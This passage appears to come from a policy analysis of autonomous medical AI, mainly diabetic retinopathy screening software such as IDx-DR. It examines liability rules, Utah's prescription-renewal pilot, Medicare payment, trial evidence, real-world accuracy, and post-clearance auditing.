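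Several provisions address the problems of proof that Cohen describes. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

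A company remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured patient. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit could matter for an eye disease that develops over a decade.

Even under the directive, a missed case doesn't prove a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no diagnostic test is perfect. An earlier ruling, from 2015, suggests how a patient might succeed. The EU's Court of Justice held that a Boston Scientific pacemaker or implantable defibrillator could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that the particular device would fail.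 All clinics with the same version of a diagnostic program have, in effect, devices from one group. If measurements showed that an update had cut the software's sensitivity well below its published level, a patient whose disease it missed could rely on that drop instead of explaining why it misread one photograph.

CE certification doesn't block these lawsuits, so Europe has no equivalent of *Riegel*. The directive covers makers and sellers of products, and national malpractice law still governs doctors and hospitals. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents, duties that Cognizant also lists. If a hospital ignored a label limit, plaintiffs would probably use that failure against it in court.

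### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a different arrangement for treatment. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for companies testing new services, and Doctronic got permission under such a pilot for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. According to news reports from the launch in January 2026, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI acted alone, and the company had bought malpractice insurance that covered the AI.

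Utah's arrangement for automatic prescription renewals treats the software more like a practitioner than a device. A physician has to act on IDx-DR's result, so a patient with a complaint has at least two possible defendants. No physician decides on an automatic renewal, although a human wrote the original prescription. Responsibility is simpler to assign in Utah because the company can hardly blame a clinician who wasn't involved, but the patient depends more heavily on the company's insurance. The retinal products also had to pass prospective trials for the FDA before launch, while Utah relied on a supervised start.

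The harm from a wrong renewal depends on the drug. Doctors would have renewed most stable prescriptions anyway, but a renewal can go through without a needed blood test or despite an interaction with a new drug. No yearly test catches these errors, though a pharmacist may.

The AMA objects to the pilot, and its chief executive, John Whyte, criticized it in *The Salt Lake Tribune* (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Under an AMA policy from June 2026, AI tools for diagnosis or prescribing should work at the direction of the treating physician (Texas Medical Association, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). The Cicero Institute, a policy organization in Austin, would go further than Utah and has drafted model legislation for an autonomous AI provider. A resolution submitted to the AMA's private practice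 section in March 2026 asked the association to draft laws against giving AI "providers" an independent license.

Licensing an AI would let the state discipline it, but discipline works on people partly because they fear losing their livelihood. Suspending the AI's license would amount to suspending the company's product, which the state can already do by ending the pilot.

### Does insurance prevent errors?

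A critic can object that this only moves money. Insurance pays after a patient has lost vision, and a company able to insure against its mistakes may have less reason to fix them. Clinics may also stop worrying about the software's accuracy once someone else pays for its errors.

The argument for holding the software company liable is that it can reduce errors and would then have a financial reason to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have the disease, that the software misses 13% of those, and that one in 500 missed patients wins $500,000. The company's expected damages are $13 a test. A version that missed half as many patients would save $6.50 a test, or $650,000 a year for a company that sells 100,000 tests. A family doctor who paid the same damages could not improve the software. Insurers can also require monitoring or refuse to cover a poor product. The clinic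 would still be liable for lost referrals and for tests that nobody repeated, so it would still have a reason to prevent them.

This reply depends on injured patients making claims, and few do. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined records from New York hospitals in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Patients wrongly given the all-clear are even less likely to know that something went wrong. If only one in ten of the expected claims is made, the saving in the example falls from $650,000 to $65,000 a year, which would not pay for much engineering. With so few claims, insurers also have little data for setting premiums that reflect a product's accuracy.

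Software errors are also harder to insure than a doctor's errors because one fault can affect every clinic at once. If a faulty update lowered sensitivity from 87% to 77% for a year, the company in the example would miss 2,300 patients instead of 1,300. The resulting claims could exhaust a policy large enough for ordinary ones. Liability gives the company a reason to look for such a fault, but if it learned of the fault only from claims, the patients would already have gone a year without treatment.

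## Putting the test into clinics and paying for it

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her family doctor for a routine check. She sees well and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy, so the label allows the doctor to order the test. Six sites tried this arrangement for three months, screening patients during their already scheduled primary care visits (Robeznieks, 2025, *Sutter Health’s use of AI-enabled cameras gets eye-opening results*).

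With IDx-DR, an assistant needs about 10 minutes to take the photographs, and the result appears within 60 seconds, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, the report of the ACCESS trial. The maker of AEYE-DS says its whole test takes one to two minutes.

If retakes fail and the patient needs dilating drops, the visit takes longer, which is awkward in a busy practice. The drops can also cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure in a few people. Camera operators in the IDx-DR trial dilated pupils in primary care offices, so Dvey-Aharon and colleagues are wrong to write that only eye-care providers can do it. Many photographs may also be unusable. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, cites a Thai field study in which the software rejected 8 to 39% of images.

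The doctor has the result before the patient leaves. If it is negative, the next test is a year away. If it is positive, someone at the clinic has to book an appointment with an eye specialist and check that the patient went. This can be a lot of work. KFF Health News describes a group of clinics that did about 700 exams in a year. Nearly a quarter were positive, which meant roughly 170 referrals to follow up.

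### How Medicare prices a test that nobody reads

Medicare pays doctors from a fee schedule that gives each service a number of relative value units. The units cover the clinician's work, practice expenses, and malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts them for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, about $33.40 in 2026 for most doctors. An AMA committee recommends the values, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets them.

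In January 2021, almost three years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the AMA introduced billing code 92229 for the test. The code covers retinal imaging with automated analysis and a report at the point of care. Its value for clinician work is zero because no clinician interprets the photographs.

CMS had to price the test from the practice's expenses, a method that suits software badly. It adds up what a practice uses for each patient, such as staff time, supplies and wear on equipment, and has usually treated software and license fees as overhead, like rent. But autonomous diagnostic AI does the part of the service that the clinician used to do, and the fee schedule had no category for software that does this.

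CMS rejected the AMA committee's values and let the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set their own rates. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening* reports that the contractors paid less than the committee had recommended, and that the American Academy of Ophthalmology objected. In 2022 CMS set a national rate using the value of contact lens modification, another service that involves no clinician work. So the rate isn't based on the software's development cost or the result's value to the patient.

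The national payment for the automated test was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Optos' *2026 retinal imaging CPT codes and rates* lists $46.76 for 2026, whether the clinic tests one eye or both. Medicare pays less when people read the photographs: $30.39 when a physician interprets them remotely and $18.70 when other staff review them.

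Whether $46.76 is enough depends on how many patients a clinic tests. If the camera costs $18,000, as it did in 2018, and lasts five years, and each test takes ten minutes of an assistant's time at $30 an hour, a clinic that does 700 tests a year would have about $37 left from each payment for the software fee and everything else. With 200 tests it would have about $24, and with 100 tests less than $6. A small practice could therefore lose money on every test even if the software were cheap.

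Clinics can also benefit from the test through quality measures. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) publishes HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing health plans that includes the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye exam. NCQA changed the wording of that measure so that autonomous exams count, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Medicare has a similar measure in the program that raises or lowers doctors' pay according to their performance. AEYE Health advertises both measures as reasons to buy its product.

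These measures give a clinic credit for testing a patient, even if the result is positive and the patient never sees a specialist. The clinic therefore has a stronger financial reason to test patients than to follow them up.

### How many patients get the test

Few patients had the test in the first three years of its billing code, 92229. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, summarizes Stanford research on the records of 62 American health care organizations. Among almost 5 million patients with diabetes, the researchers found 3,440 billed under the code, which they give as 0.09%. (It is 0.07% of the full 5 million, so they probably counted only patients with records since 2021.) Use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same two years, remote imaging with a human reader rose by 185%, so many clinics were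 willing to photograph eyes but had people read the images.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite this research for their claim that the two systems before AEYE-DS account for less than 0.1% of all screenings in the United States. Their product competes with those systems, and they use the wrong denominator. The 0.09% is a share of all patients with diabetes, including those who had no screening. Among patients billed under any of the study's eye-imaging codes, the share was 2.2%. That isn't a share of screenings either, because it includes scans of people with known disease and leaves out eye exams without imaging.

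If half of people with diabetes have an eye exam each year, 58.6 automated tests per 100,000 patients is roughly 0.12% of the 50,000 exams. The competitor's figure is therefore about right for 2023, but the data are too old to support a claim about 2026.

Private insurance claims also suggest that few people with diabetes get the test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, counted 14,133 uses of any AI software among 16 million adults between 2018 and 2023. Three-quarters were for an analysis of the coronary arteries, leaving 3,558 for all other products. Even if all of those were retinal tests, only about 0.2% of the adults with diabetes would have had one in three years, assuming a tenth of the adults had diabetes.

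Other statistics make adoption look higher. Manatt reports that the number of Medicare patients receiving AI-enabled care rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, but coronary software and a heart-test trial at the Mayo Clinic account for much of that growth. Hanhart and colleagues repeat the manufacturer's statement that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics. That may be correct, but the number of clinics is a poor guide to how often they use the test. About 40 million Americans have diabetes, so the 2023 rate implies some 23,000 tests a year nationally. If 1,000 clinics had done all of them, each would have tested about two patients a month. The 62 organizations may also be unrepresentative, since more than 80% of their patients with an automated test lived in the South.

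The Stanford researchers list cost, lack of awareness, the difficulty of fitting the software into clinics' systems, and the restriction to authorized cameras as obstacles. Billing has also been an obstacle. In May 2026, more than five years after the billing code took effect, CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) noted continuing questions about how to report it.

### The randomized trials

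ACCESS tested whether young people with diabetes are more likely to get an eye exam if their diabetes clinic does it during a visit. Between November 2021 and June 2022, investigators at two Johns Hopkins sites in Baltimore enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 who had not had an eye exam in the past six months. They randomly assigned 81 to a test with IDx-DR at the clinic visit and 83 to a referral to an eye-care provider. The referral group also received a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to get one.

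All 81 patients in the software group completed the exam, and none needed drops. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) completed one within six months, not counting one patient who had joined another study by mistake. The investigators had expected about 60%.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the design almost guaranteed a completion rate near 100%, because the patients had already agreed to take part and were in the building. A clinic that took photographs and sent them to a human reader might have done as well. The investigators considered that comparison but chose ordinary referral because it is the standard of care. ACCESS is therefore strong evidence for testing patients where they already are, but it does not show how much of the benefit depends on software making the diagnosis.

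Follow-up was less impressive. The software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months. The paper compares this with 22% in the referral group, but patients who have just heard that they have eye disease have a much stronger reason to go than patients due for a checkup. Among all patients in each group, 16 of 81 saw an eye-care provider after the software test and 18 of 82 after the referral, which is practically the same. The software did change who went, since all 16 had a positive result and none of the 18 had diabetic eye disease.

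The FDA had not cleared IDx-DR for patients under 22, so a retina specialist reviewed every photograph as a precaution. Judged against that review, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 15 of the 25 patients it flagged did not have the disease. Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, was an author of the study.

In ordinary clinics the gains have been smaller. According to HCPLive, the share of patients with an annual eye exam rose from 65.2% to 72.8% in Stanford's program of clinics using IDx-DR. In a Johns Hopkins comparison of its own primary care sites, 54.5% of patients at sites with the software had annual testing in 2021, compared with 40.3% at sites without it. The sites were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed beforehand. Abràmoff was also a co-author of that study, according to Ophthalmology Times (2024).

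The other randomized trial, which Abràmoff led at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, measured specialists' productivity. The investigators randomized clinic days instead of patients, with 51 days using IDx-DR and 54 without it. Specialists completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per hour on days with the software and 1.14 on days without it, a gain of 40%. The software saved specialists time because patients it cleared could finish the visit without a specialist's examination.

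Part of that gain comes from counting a patient cleared by software as a completed visit. The trial also took place where patients were already waiting for specialists, so the time saved went to others in the queue. In American family practices, by contrast, many patients never see the specialist.

### How many positives reach a specialist

*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers six studies comparing AI with human grading or ordinary referral. In a Stanford program, 35.5% of patients in the AI workflow went to a follow-up appointment within three months, compared with 12% when people read the images. At a clinic in St. Louis, the figures were 55.4% and 18.7%. Rahmati and colleagues classify the software in both places as an assistant to human graders, so neither result comes from a fully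 autonomous service.

The pooled result, that AI multiplies the odds of follow-up by 1.89, isn't much use. It is lower than the separate estimates for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), although a combined estimate should normally fall between the two. The Johns Hopkins comparison, which supplied 17,590 of the 20,108 patients, measured annual testing, not whether patients with positive results saw a specialist.

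The best evidence on whether immediate results lead more patients to see a specialist comes from RAIDERS, a randomized trial in Rwanda described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The software flagged 275 of 827 patients for referral. The investigators gave some of these patients the result at once and others only after a human had graded the images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Because the software had flagged everyone in both groups, the difference of 12 percentage points is a fair estimate of the effect of faster results, although it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

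### A comparison with ordinary eye exams

The earlier comparison with ordinary eye exams assumed that everyone tested got a result and that half of the flagged patients followed up. The trials and clinic studies allow a more realistic comparison. At the 12.3% prevalence in the first AEYE-DS trial, 123 of 1,000 people with diabetes would have mtmDR. If half of the 1,000 attended an ordinary exam, and people with the disease were as likely to attend as anyone else, eye doctors would see about 62 of the 123.

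Now suppose that clinics test all 1,000 people with software that performs as IDx-DR did in its main trial. It returns a result for 96.1% of them and has a sensitivity of 87.4%, so it flags about 103 of the people with the disease. If 60% of those go to the specialist, about 62 are seen. The software finds about 41 more people with the disease than the ordinary exams reached, but the clinics lose the same number between the positive result and the specialist's office.

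The result depends heavily on the 60%, as the follow-up rates from the studies show.

| Follow-up rate | Share who attend | People with mtmDR seen, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, AI workflow | 35.5% | 37 |
| Rwanda, immediate result | 51.5% | 53 |
| St. Louis, AI workflow | 55.4% | 57 |
| Assumed in the example | 60% | 62 |
| ACCESS, software group | 64% | 66 |
| Ordinary exam, half attend | no referral needed | 62 |

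The share of patients who already get eye exams matters as much. If only 22% of people attended ordinary exams, as in the ACCESS referral group, eye doctors would see 27 people with the disease, and the software would do better as long as more than about 26% of flagged patients followed up. The test therefore helps most where few patients now see an eye doctor, provided the clinic can get flagged patients to an appointment. These conditions may conflict, because whatever keeps patients from a yearly exam, such as cost or distance, can also keep them from a follow-up appointment.

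The comparison favors the ordinary exam, because eye doctors often miss early disease and far fewer than 62 people might be diagnosed. But the same doctors could miss the disease in a patient the software had correctly flagged and send that patient home.

Even when both approaches reach 62 people, the software uses much less of specialists' time. Ordinary exams take 500 appointments. With the software, specialists would also see people with false alarms or unusable photographs, but at a follow-up rate of 60% they would need only about 140 appointments in total. Clinics could give the other 360 appointments to patients who need treatment, the kind of gain the Bangladesh trial measured. However, several hundred people would no longer have a complete eye exam.

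The quality measures would not count the lost referrals. A clinic that switched from ordinary exams to the software would raise its completion rate from 50% to about 96%, while the number of people with retinopathy who saw a specialist stayed the same.

Clinics would do better to add the test to ordinary exams than to replace those exams with it. Suppose the 500 people who attend ordinary exams keep going, and clinics test only the other 500. The software would flag about 52 people with the disease, and at a follow-up rate of 60%, about 31 of them would see a specialist. With the 62 from ordinary exams, the total would be more than 90 of the 123 people with the disease. Even at the Stanford follow-up rate of 35.5%, it would be about 80.

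Most of this gain comes from taking photographs in a place patients already visit, which clinics can also do with human readers. The software adds an immediate answer. If human readers were equally accurate but took days to reply, about 41 of the 103 flagged people would see a specialist at the Rwandan rates, compared with 53 if they heard at once. The software also needs no human readers, which matters most where they are scarce.

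Estimates of the effect on eyesight come from modeling. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, which Abràmoff co-wrote, simulates patients over five years. It predicts vision loss in 1,535 of every 100,000 people with the software test and 1,625 with an eye-care provider's exam, or one fewer case per about 1,100 people. Whether real clinics achieve this depends largely on how many flagged patients see a specialist.

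## Checking accuracy after clearance

The software in these products stays the same until the company updates it, but its accuracy can still change in clinics because the camera, the operator and the patients can differ from those in the trial. Researchers call this change drift. Clinics can also find that fewer patients get a result than in the trial. This separate problem is much easier to notice, because staff see the software reject photographs and can refer the patient. If the software starts to miss disease, staff are less likely to notice because they see only more negative results.

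A new camera can reduce accuracy even when nearly everyone still gets a result. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that when Digital Diagnostics adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera, sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% in the original trial. The share of participants who got a result was almost unchanged, at 95.8%. Much of the loss came from the handheld camera's smaller, lower-contrast photographs. Reading-center experts who graded the same photographs found only 67.2% of the diseased eyes, while the software found 79.6%. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, but the experts also missed all 14, so a human reader would not have caught them.

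The paper argues that the handheld version would still find more disease overall if it reached at least 7% more patients than the desktop version. That is correct for a country as a whole, but a clinic that already owns the desktop camera would gain no patients by switching and would miss more cases.

### Patients who get no result

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. It returned a result for 555 of them (63.4%), compared with 96.1% in the main trial. Staff could not photograph 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%).

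Most of this gap probably comes from the procedure. The hospital used no dilating drops because they can raise eye pressure and no ophthalmologist was present. The study's rules also barred staff from retaking photographs the software had rejected. The German figure is close to the 64.7% of participants in the 2017 trial who had usable photographs after the first attempt, without drops.

The operator mattered too. One nurse got no photographs from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. A medical student's share of rejected photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 18.8% after a break of 196 days. These percentages are rough because the student examined only 86 patients, but they suggest a problem for practices that test a few patients a month, whose operators rarely take photographs.

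Older patients and those with small pupils were the hardest to test. Among patients with pupils under 3 mm, only 32% got a result. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while those whose photographs the software rejected were 61.

In a larger study from the same hospital, which probably includes many of the same people, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result but 52.7% among all 1,716 patients (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*). The study's figures imply that 313 patients had mtmDR, of whom the software flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. The lower percentage counts those 130 as missed.

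If the hospital refers everyone without a result, it sends 295 of the 313 patients with mtmDR (94%) to an ophthalmologist, but it refers 900 of its 1,716 patients in total, more than half. If it sends patients without a result home, it misses nearly half of all patients with mtmDR. The disease was more common in patients without a result (23%) than in those with one (16%).

The 90.2% doesn't show that the software kept its accuracy outside the trial. The reference standard in Karlsburg was an ophthalmologist's examination, which tends to find less early disease than a reading center does. The two German papers name the product as IDx-DR, which has FDA authorization, but the European version returns one of four grades of disease, while the FDA-authorized version returns one of two results.

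Many other studies leave unusable images out of their main accuracy figures. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%, both "among gradable images". In one study described in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a trained technician took every photograph in a dark room, and only 69% were good enough to analyze.

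### Seven algorithms on veterans' photographs

A clinic choosing a product needs to know how several products perform on the same patients. For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part in such a comparison. Five companies submitted seven algorithms, which analyzed 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Measured against the graders of the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, the algorithms had sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificities from 60.4% to 83.7%.

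The paper names the companies but labels the algorithms A to G, so a clinic can't tell which one did badly. One algorithm had FDA authorization. It was presumably EyeArt, because IDx, the only other company with an authorized product at the time, did not take part. The veterans' photographs were taken with a Topcon camera that EyeArt's 2020 clearance did not cover.

The lowest figures understate the software's accuracy. Lee and colleagues counted a patient as needing referral if the VA graders saw any retinopathy, even mild, or could not grade the photographs. Patients with ungradable photographs made up 46% of these cases (3,861 of 8,465). If the software could read such a patient's photographs and found no disease, the study counted that as a miss.

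Specialists also regraded a sample of 735 screening visits. In that sample, two algorithms detected 92.7% of the cases, compared with 82.2% for the VA graders, but gave more false alarms. More seriously, one algorithm detected only 74.4% of proliferative cases. The published statistics are consistent with 11 misses among 43 patients, all of whom the VA graders had caught.

The study also supports the use of dilating drops. In Atlanta, where every patient's pupils were dilated, 2.5% of visits were ungradable, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, where dilation was not routine. The two cities' patients differed in other ways, so drops may not explain the whole difference.

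### Eight products in the English screening program

The photographs in the VA study date from 2006 to 2018, and the software is now several versions old. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, reported much better results for severe disease and also published them by product. It used 201,438 screening visits from North East London in 2021 and 2022. Eight of the 25 companies invited took part.

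| Product | Sensitivity for referable disease | Sensitivity for proliferative disease | Flagged among patients without referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
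| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

Even the least sensitive product detected 95.8% of proliferative cases, the same share that the program's first-line human graders referred. Most of the missed patients had mild retinopathy and signs of disease in the macula.

EyeArt is the only one of the eight cleared in the US, but the FDA clearances described earlier cover version 2, not version 3.0.0. Digital Diagnostics and iHealthScreen were among the invited companies that did not take part. Rudnicka and colleagues note that some companies may have declined because they feared poor results, so the eight could be better than average.

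These sensitivities are not directly comparable with those from the American trials, for two reasons. First, the English program refers patients at ETDRS level 35 only if they also have macular disease, and nearly all of IDx-DR's misses in its trial were at that level. Second, the English reference standard was the program's final human grade of the same photographs that the software analyzed. In the handheld-camera trial, sensitivity for diseased eyes was 97.3% against human grades of the same photographs and 79.6% against the reading center's wider images.

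The English study, like Scotland's program, counted any sign of retinopathy as a positive result, which raises the number of false alarms. EyeArt flagged 26.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, so an American family practice using that threshold would refer about a quarter of such patients to a specialist.

Accuracy also varied with patient age. Among patients with no referable disease, EyeArt flagged 32% of those aged 30 to 44 and 56% of those aged 75 or over. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in the oldest group. The same software could therefore give noticeably different results in a clinic with many elderly patients than in one with younger patients.

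Products also differed in how they handled bad photographs. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the visits that human graders called ungradable, while MONA flagged only about 36% and accepted the rest. MONA may have read some of those photographs correctly, but giving more patients a result isn't an advantage if some of the results come from photographs too poor to support them.

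### What US law requires after clearance

A manufacturer must report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centers have reporting duties too. Physicians' offices, including the family practices for which companies designed the retinal products, may report but are not required to.

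A company that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days. Most recalls are voluntary, although the agency can order one. The rules on new clearances for significant software changes still apply.

None of these duties requires the company or the clinic to measure accuracy after launch. The FDA can order makers of some devices to study them after launch, but the special controls for retinal software include no such requirement.

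FDA's *TPLC* page for retinal diagnostic software, which seems to cover the years since about 2021, listed one adverse-event report and no recalls as of May 2026. The 2025 report is coded as raised eye pressure and glaucoma. The listing doesn't give the cause, but this could be a reaction to dilating drops or a case of glaucoma that the software did not flag.

The software must have missed far more patients than that. It would miss about 290 a year at the 2023 rate of roughly 23,000 tests a year, assuming a prevalence of 10% and the sensitivity IDx-DR had in its trial.

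Missed diagnoses rarely lead to reports, for some of the same reasons that they rarely lead to lawsuits. An eye doctor must find the disease, learn that software cleared the patient earlier and get the old photographs. Someone must then conclude that the delay contributed to a serious injury and tell the manufacturer or the FDA. A rise in eye pressure soon after a patient receives eye drops is much easier to connect with the test.

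The lack of follow-up evidence extends well beyond retinal software. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, but their table classes four as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results. Only three devices had trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

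The title overstates the result, because the reviewers found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which would often omit trials that began after authorization. The count also includes many assistive products. Even so, the review makes it unlikely that studies of patient outcomes are common for any type of AI device. It also cites an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Recalls can therefore address problems after clearance, but mostly those that somebody notices.

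### How a clinic could audit the all-clears

A clinic can find missed cases by having experts read the photographs of some patients whom the software cleared. In the English program, a second person already rereads 10% of the images in which the first human grader saw no retinopathy. The clinic would choose cleared patients at random and mix in some positives, so that the expert doesn't expect every image to be normal.

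The number of photographs needed depends on how rare missed cases are. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the software's sensitivity has fallen to 87% from its usual 97%, which is about the level IDx-DR reached against experts who read the same photographs. Suppose also that the software's specificity is 90% and that 10% of patients have mtmDR that an expert can see in the photographs.

| | Software working normally | Sensitivity down 10 points |
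|---|---|---|
| Missed cases per 1,000 patients tested | 3 | 13 |
| Correctly cleared per 1,000 | 810 | 810 |
| Share of cleared patients with the disease | 0.37% | 1.58% |
| Expected missed cases among 350 cleared patients | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Chance of finding 4 or more | 4% | 80% |

The clinic would therefore have experts read 350 negatives and investigate if they found four or more missed cases. This rule gives a false alarm about once in 25 audits and detects the ten-point fall four times out of five. To detect a fall in sensitivity of only five points, the clinic would need about 1,050 negatives. If only 5% of its patients had the disease, it would need about 730 to detect the ten-point fall.

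The clinic could not spot this fall by watching the share of positive results, which would drop only from 18.7% to 17.7%. It should still track the share of patients who get no result, for each camera and operator, because that costs nothing and can show that an operator needs more training.

An expert's mistakes can set off false alarms in the audit. If the expert wrongly saw disease in 1% of the cleared patients, that would add three or four false misses to the sample, and the alarm would go off about 70% of the time even if nothing were wrong with the AI. A second expert should therefore confirm each suspected miss without knowing the first expert's answer.

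The severity of a miss matters too. IDx-DR missed no proliferative cases in its trial, so one confirmed miss of that kind would justify an investigation regardless of the total number of misses.

Few practices could do this alone. A clinic that tests 700 patients a year, nearly a quarter of whom test positive, would have about 530 negatives and need an expert to read 350 of them. At the $30.39 that Medicare pays a physician to read such images remotely, those readings would cost about $10,600, roughly a third of what the clinic would earn from 700 tests at the Medicare rate. A practice that does 100 tests a year would need more than four years to collect 350 negatives. If fifty clinics pooled their results, each would need expert readings of only seven negatives.

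Pooling results across clinics could hide a fault in one clinic's camera. The group should record the camera and software version for every photograph and start a new sample after each update. Otherwise, results from the old version would hide a drop in the new version's accuracy.

The manufacturer can best organize the audit, since photographs from many clinics pass through its servers. Vara, for example, monitors its own mammography software. But a manufacturer has a financial interest in finding few errors, so an independent reading center should choose the sample and grade it. Clinics could require this in their contracts and ask to see the results for each software version.

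Rereading photographs also can't reveal disease that the camera failed to capture, such as the 14 vision-threatening cases that both the software and the experts missed on the handheld pictures. A clinic would have to give some cleared patients a full eye examination to find such cases.

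## Closing normal cases without a reader in Europe

American clinics mostly use retinal software on patients who have no appointment with an eye specialist. In Europe, three companies have certificates for software that removes cases from a specialist's queue. Oxipit's ChestLink closes normal chest X-rays, Skin Analytics' DERM discharges people whose skin lesions look harmless, and Vara's Autonomous Triage closes clearly normal screening mammograms. All three do autonomous rule-out, which AutoPap also did with Pap smears and Scotland's software does with retinal photographs.

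If IDx-DR misses disease in someone who was never going to see an eye doctor, the patient is not much worse off than before. But when rule-out software wrongly clears a patient, that patient loses a reading that a radiologist or dermatologist would have done. The loss is smaller than the software's miss rate suggests, because the clinician would have missed some of the same cases. The benefit goes to other patients in the queue, who get the specialist's time.

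As in Scotland's program, a false positive just means that a clinician reads a case they would have read anyway, so a company can set its software to close only the cases it scores as safest.

### How the threshold trades reading time against missed disease

The software scores how likely each case is to be abnormal and closes the cases below a threshold, called the operating point. A higher threshold closes more cases but misses more disease. Suppose 100,000 women have a screening mammogram, 600 of them have cancer, and two radiologists normally read every exam, as they do in most European programs. The counts below are invented.

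| Exams closed | Cancers among them | Share of all cancers | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 70,000 | 18 | 3% | 140,000 |

Each step down the table saves another 40,000 readings. The first step adds four missed cancers and the second adds twelve, because the software has already closed the easiest exams. The bottom row averages one missed cancer for every 7,800 readings saved, but the last 40,000 readings saved add one for every 3,300. The second rate is the one to consider when choosing between the bottom two rows.

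### Chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a Class IIb certificate for ChestLink in 2022. The software issues a normal report only for adults who stood for a chest X-ray taken from back to front, according to *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), a study of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. In earlier tests on about a million X-rays, it produced reports for 10% to 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset.

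Three evaluations show how much the setting matters.

| Setting | Films | Share abnormal | Sensitivity | Normal films closed | Share of all films closed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Oulu | 9,579 | 52% | 99.8% | 36.4% | about 18% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 99.1% | 28% | about 8% |
| Leiden University Medical Center | about 20,000 | about half | 99.9% | 30–40% | 15–20% |

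The Oulu results come from Oxipit, which supplied the software, and the Leiden results come from an Oxipit case study. The Danish evaluation is *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in March 2023.

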